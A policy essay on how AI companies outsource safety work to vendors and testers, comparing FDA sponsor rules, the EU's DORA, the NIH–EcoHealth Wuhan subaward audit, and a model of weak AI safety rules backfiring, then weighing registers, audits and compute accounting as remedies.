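One weakness of the rule is that a sponsor can transfer all its duties with a single general statement. The regulator can still pursue the company that took them on, but that company may be much poorer. Victims may be better placed, because sponsors can't shed potential liability by delegating, according to a lawyer quoted in FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs*. She also said that sponsors once outsourced mainly monitoring and recruitment but now tend to outsource almost the whole trial, so the rule evidently hasn't deterred them from outsourcing.

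A clear division of duties also doesn't ensure that anyone does the work well. In the early 2000s, the drug company Aventis hired a contractor, PPD, to help run a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek with about 24,000 patients. One doctor in Alabama committed fraud in the trial and later went to prison. A former PPD employee told Congress in 2008 that she had seen warning signs at the doctor's clinic. The FDA held the trial's sponsor responsible for poor oversight, but its warning letter came about five years after the trial.

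### Banks and their computers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial companies that buy computing services. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, these companies remain "fully responsible" at all times for meeting their obligations. Unlike drug sponsors, which can transfer their regulatory duties, banks can't transfer these obligations.

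DORA also requires financial companies to keep a register of all their contracts for computing services, a provision quoted in the EBA's *Request for Clarification on Article 28(3) of Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*. For important functions, the contract must give the company and its regulator the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

One provider of connectivity and 5G networks questioned whether DORA's contract terms should apply to it, since it was already subject to the EU's general cybersecurity law. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, replied that DORA takes precedence for financial companies and that these companies can't delegate their duties. A bank can therefore tell a reluctant supplier that the law requires these terms. By contrast, an AI company that asks a vendor for audit rights usually has to rely on its bargaining power.

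DORA makes clear who is responsible and has produced a record of which companies depend on which suppliers. It is too new for good evidence on whether it has made failures rarer. A small bank also lacks the means to inspect Amazon's data centres properly, even though it is fully responsible, which is partly why DORA lets EU authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly.

### The Wuhan subaward

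In 2014, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, gave EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, a grant for work on bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a subaward. NIH had no direct relationship with the institute. It was supposed to monitor EcoHealth, which was supposed to monitor the institute.

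*The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit of three EcoHealth grants worth about $8 million, found that both organizations monitored the work poorly. The audit was done by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the US health department, which includes NIH. NIH had required EcoHealth to notify it immediately if an experiment produced a virus that grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain. EcoHealth's progress report for the year to May 2019 was due that September, but EcoHealth submitted it in August 2021, the month after NIH first asked for it.

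When NIH finally read the report, it concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had crossed the threshold for immediate notification. EcoHealth disputed this and said it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report. The auditors, who didn't judge the science, agreed with NIH that an annual report isn't immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how and when EcoHealth should notify it. NIH told the auditors it didn't believe the experiments were associated with the virus that causes Covid-19.

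EcoHealth had the right to examine the institute's records. Its staff met the institute's staff at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019 and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year. But when NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks in November 2021, EcoHealth passed on the request and the institute didn't supply them. The institute had stopped cooperating after the Covid-19 outbreak, and a contract signed in New York gave EcoHealth little power to make it cooperate.

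All 11 of EcoHealth's subaward agreements that were subject to federal content rules lacked at least one required item. EcoHealth also failed for at least five years to report its subawards to a federal database, and there was no sign that NIH had noticed before July 2020.

#### The separate dispute over the funding pause

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. NIH questioned EcoHealth about its work in 2016 and decided that the pause didn't cover it. Critics in Congress have long disagreed. The auditors found late reports and missing records, but expressly took no position on this dispute.

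Even if NIH was wrong, that wouldn't prove anyone used the subaward to get around the pause. NIH had reviewed and approved the proposed experiments, so a mistaken reading of the rule is at least as likely as a plan to evade it.

#### What the government changed

HHS barred EcoHealth and its former president from federal funding for five years in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025). HHS had already issued a debarment notice against the Wuhan institute in September 2023, and its *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) lists that notice among the evidence. These penalties may deter others, but they came years after the missed deadlines.

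NIH also tried a stricter contract clause, first proposing that foreign subrecipients hand over copies of their notebooks and data at least every six months. COGR (2023), an association of research institutions, supported the other new contract terms but objected to this one. NIH (2023) then settled for access to copies at least once a year. A yearly deadline would still have revealed the problem in Wuhan sooner, if NIH had enforced it.

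Two years later, NIH (2025) announced that it would stop issuing grants with foreign subawards inside them and would instead give foreign partners separate awards linked to the main one, so that it could track the money directly. The policy doesn't apply to payments to foreign consultants, so a project can still use some outside labour abroad without a separate award.

### Making the AI company responsible for its vendors

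A law could apply the banking rule to AI companies. They could then pay anyone to carry out a safety duty but would remain responsible for the result. This would address the problem of vendors that can't pay for the harm they cause. The vendor in the earlier example had too little to lose to justify spending $2 million on a precaution. If Halden had to pay for the whole leak, it would save money by insisting on the precaution, or even by paying for it.

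Halden would have to supervise its vendors more closely, and some outside work would become too expensive. A vendor that knew Halden would pay for everything might also become careless, so Halden would want a contract that let it recover part of any loss from the vendor. Stricter supervision would increase the risk that a court would treat Halden as a joint employer, though a law could exclude safety rules from that decision.

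Better definitions are an easier way to fix commitments that name only the company. American legislators could borrow the EU's wording about work done "on behalf of" a provider. Halden could rewrite its own policy to cover anyone who can question, copy or alter a model without safeguards, whoever employs them. That would include the virologists and a cloud technician with access to the weights, but not the electrician at the data centre.

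The main drawback for Halden is the added time. If background checks take six weeks and the release is five weeks away, Halden has to delay the release or start recruiting earlier. People would also argue about whether a partner was working on Halden's behalf, as they already do in EU law.

### Counting outside staff and computing power

When a promise depends on a number or a share, the simplest fix is to count all the staff and computing power the company uses, including what it outsources. In the earlier example of 500 researchers and 300 contract workers, keeping one in five on safety would then take 160 people instead of 100.

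Vendors often work for several customers, so it makes sense to count hours. If those 300 people spend half their time on the company's models, they count as 150, and the company needs 130 safety workers. The same method works for computing power. The company would need reliable records from its vendors and would have to count their safety work and capability work on the same terms.

An upper limit is harder to design. If a cap on staff included outside testers, a company that found a worrying ability in a model shortly before release might be unable to bring in more people to investigate it. Exempting evaluations would solve that, but someone would then have to check that the work called "evaluation" wasn't training.

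### Flow-down clauses, audits and late warnings

A flow-down clause could require the virologists' vendor to run background checks and to impose the same duty on any recruiter it used. It could also require prompt incident reports, since delays add up when several companies are involved. If Halden must publish an incident within 15 days after it happens, and a recruiter and a vendor each take a week to pass on the report, Halden has one day left to publish.

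Such clauses can fail, as in the Wuhan case. EcoHealth's agreements lacked required terms, and some cited the funding source incorrectly because staff had copied text from old agreements. A standard clause for the whole AI industry would reduce these errors and spare a vendor with five customers from following five different sets of rules.

Audit rights let the company check whether the vendor complies. EcoHealth couldn't use its right once the institute refused, but an AI company often has more power, because it can cut off a vendor's access to the model. It loses much of that power if the vendor holds a copy of the weights. So audits, and perhaps payment in stages, need to be in place before Halden hands over anything it can't take back.

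Testing contracts also need to cover faults found long after the test. The commentary in SC Media proposes that testers keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. A tester that later found a serious fault in the environment would have to notify every customer whose tests had used it, even if the fault appeared during someone else's test. Customers could also ask the tester to check their old runs against the faulty version.

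Good records alone wouldn't have led Irregular to discover the problem earlier, because the firm says it didn't know about the open connection. But once Anthropic had raised the problem, they would have made it easier to work out which other customers were affected. Keeping such records mostly takes storage and careful labelling, which is a modest burden for a large testing firm but a heavier one for a group of three researchers.

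### Registers and reporting channels

A register would list the vendors that have access to a company's unreleased models, and what they do and where. It would help a regulator notice when a company had outsourced sensitive work, or when several companies depended on the same supplier. The FDA's list of transferred duties and DORA's register of contracts are useful precedents, although neither was designed as a public list.

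Full publication would create a security risk, because it would show thieves which small firm to attack. It might also reveal what a company was building, if the list suddenly included a dozen robotics specialists. A reasonable compromise would be to give the regulator the full register and publish only the number of vendors, the type of work and the countries involved. Someone would have to check the register, though, or it could stay incomplete for years, as EcoHealth's entries did.

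The register could also make a hotline more useful to contract workers who don't know whose model they are working on. If every project had a code that appeared on workers' screens, a worker could give the code to the regulator, which could look up the company in the register. The vendor wouldn't have to pass on the complaint or even know about it.

Such a channel would attract many complaints about pay and deadlines, and staff would need to sort them. The volume looks manageable, since one report each from 1% of the roughly 30,000 people Mercor hired in 2025 would have meant 300 reports in a year. Workers would also need protection from retaliation, because a vendor can often guess who complained.

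### What are the objections?

**Small vendors would struggle with the costs.** If compliance costs $300,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a vendor that earns $3 million, but 0.1% for one that earns $300 million. Some small firms would close or sell themselves to larger ones. That could make the industry less safe, since a fault at one large supplier can affect several AI companies at once. DORA requires financial companies to apply its rules in proportion to the risk, and AI rules could do the same. Even a three-person firm needs strict checks if it holds the weights of a dangerous model, while a translator who never sees an unreleased model needs few.

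**Audits could expose trade secrets.** A vendor that works for both OpenAI and Anthropic can't let Anthropic's auditors search its systems freely. This is a strong argument against unlimited access, but an independent auditor could inspect the vendor and tell each customer only what concerns its own work. SC Media notes that a tester's records needn't reveal other customers' confidential information. The Mercor breach shows that secrets are also at risk when nobody looks closely at a vendor's security.

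**Making testers liable for leaks might leave fewer willing to do the work.** A non-profit that takes no money from AI companies could hardly accept liability for a $400 million leak. If contracts required it, the remaining testers would probably be large consulting companies, which tend to have more business ties to the companies they assess. It would be better for the AI company to carry most of the liability and for the tester to pay, up to a fixed limit, for its own carelessness. Testers also need protection from the AI company, which could use audit rights or security clauses to punish an unwelcome report.

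Nobody seems to have measured how many vendors or testers would leave under rules like these. A sensible first step would be to apply the rules to the firms that handle unreleased models, where the benefit is greatest, and see how many leave.

### When a rule for one company changes what another does

These remedies could make one company more careful but lead another to do less. Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, argues in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that food suppliers might relax their own checks if the law required only restaurants to inspect ingredients.

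His article summarises a paper published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The preprint, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), sets out the mathematics. In its scenario, a model maker builds a general-purpose AI model with a certain level of safety. An application firm adapts the model, for example to summarise doctors' notes, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

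In the simplest version, with the preprint's example values, revenue equals the product's final safety level. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the firms split the revenue equally:

Model maker's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety it adds)²

Application firm's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety it adds)²

Each firm earns half of any increase in safety, so it keeps adding safety until a little more would cost as much as it would earn. Each firm stops at 0.25, and the final level is 0.5.

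Suppose a regulator requires the application firm to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The application firm must reach that level with or without help, so the model maker stops contributing. The model maker then earns 0.245 at no cost, up from 0.188. The application firm does nearly twice as much work for almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

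| Rule | Model maker adds | Application firm adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the application firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the model maker and 1 for the application firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way. A minimum of 0.38 does more harm than one of 0.49 because it lowers the product's safety to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that, as long as each firm gets a share of the revenue, some weak rule will reduce safety however they divide it.

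The last row of the table shows that rules for both firms can double safety and leave both better off. The firms wouldn't reach this result through promises alone, because once the model maker had invested 0.5, the application firm would make more money by adding only 0.25. The rules give each firm a reason to believe the other's promise.

Laufer and colleagues also simulate firms that choose both safety and performance. In one example with three application firms, regulating only those firms made two of the three products less safe. A later abstract of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* extends the warning to rules that fall "predominantly" on application firms.

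#### Does the model apply to vendors?

The model covers firms that build on an AI company's system, while most of the vendors discussed here supply the AI company. These vendors act first and the AI company finishes the product, the reverse of the order in the model. By analogy, a weak safety rule that applied only to the AI company could let a data vendor do less checking, since the AI company would have to fix the faults anyway.

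This is a reason to combine a duty that the company can't delegate with some duties for vendors. But the effect is probably smaller than in the model, because an AI company can specify a vendor's work in a contract and refuse to pay for bad work, while the firms in the model bargain only over how to divide the revenue.

The model is also limited because it treats safety as a single number that customers can see and will pay for, and assumes that companies always obey the rule or leave the market. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. It proves that a weak rule can backfire under these assumptions, but doesn't show how often this happens.

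### What could outsiders verify?

Anyone can read a published safety policy and see whether it mentions vendors, but checking whether the company follows the policy usually requires access to contracts, buildings or records.

Background checks would be fairly easy to verify. If three of the eighteen virologists had never had one, an inspector who checked ten names at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the three. This works only if the vendor's list is complete, so the inspector should compare it with the login records for the model.

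The use of computing power is harder to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips were doing and an inspector checks a sample of the records. The aim is to show that the chips' unexplained time is too short for a forbidden training run.

For example, Halden's 20,000 rented chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If an inspector confirms what the chips did for 42 million of those hours, 1.2 million are unaccounted for. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the chips could perform at most about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours, so a separate hidden run on those machines couldn't have reached even the EU's threshold. The calculation doesn't cover chips the inspector doesn't know about, such as a partner's in another country. Cloud providers' know-your-customer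 checks could help find those.

An inspector may also want to know whether an outside tester examined the same model that the company later released. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure hardware that could confirm this without revealing the model's weights. But they consider evaluation science too immature to verify many important properties of a model, even if the tester has the same model that was released.

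Scher and Thiergart mainly consider governments that might cheat on a treaty with all the resources of a state, and most of the methods they examine would need years of research before anyone could use them. A regulator dealing with a company has an easier job because it can demand documents, send inspectors and punish false statements. Scher and Thiergart also note that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

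They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claims. These may be the only practical way to learn why a company used a vendor. Login records can show that eighteen people without background checks used a model, but to find out whether a manager chose the vendor to avoid those checks, an investigator would need the manager's messages or a colleague willing to talk.
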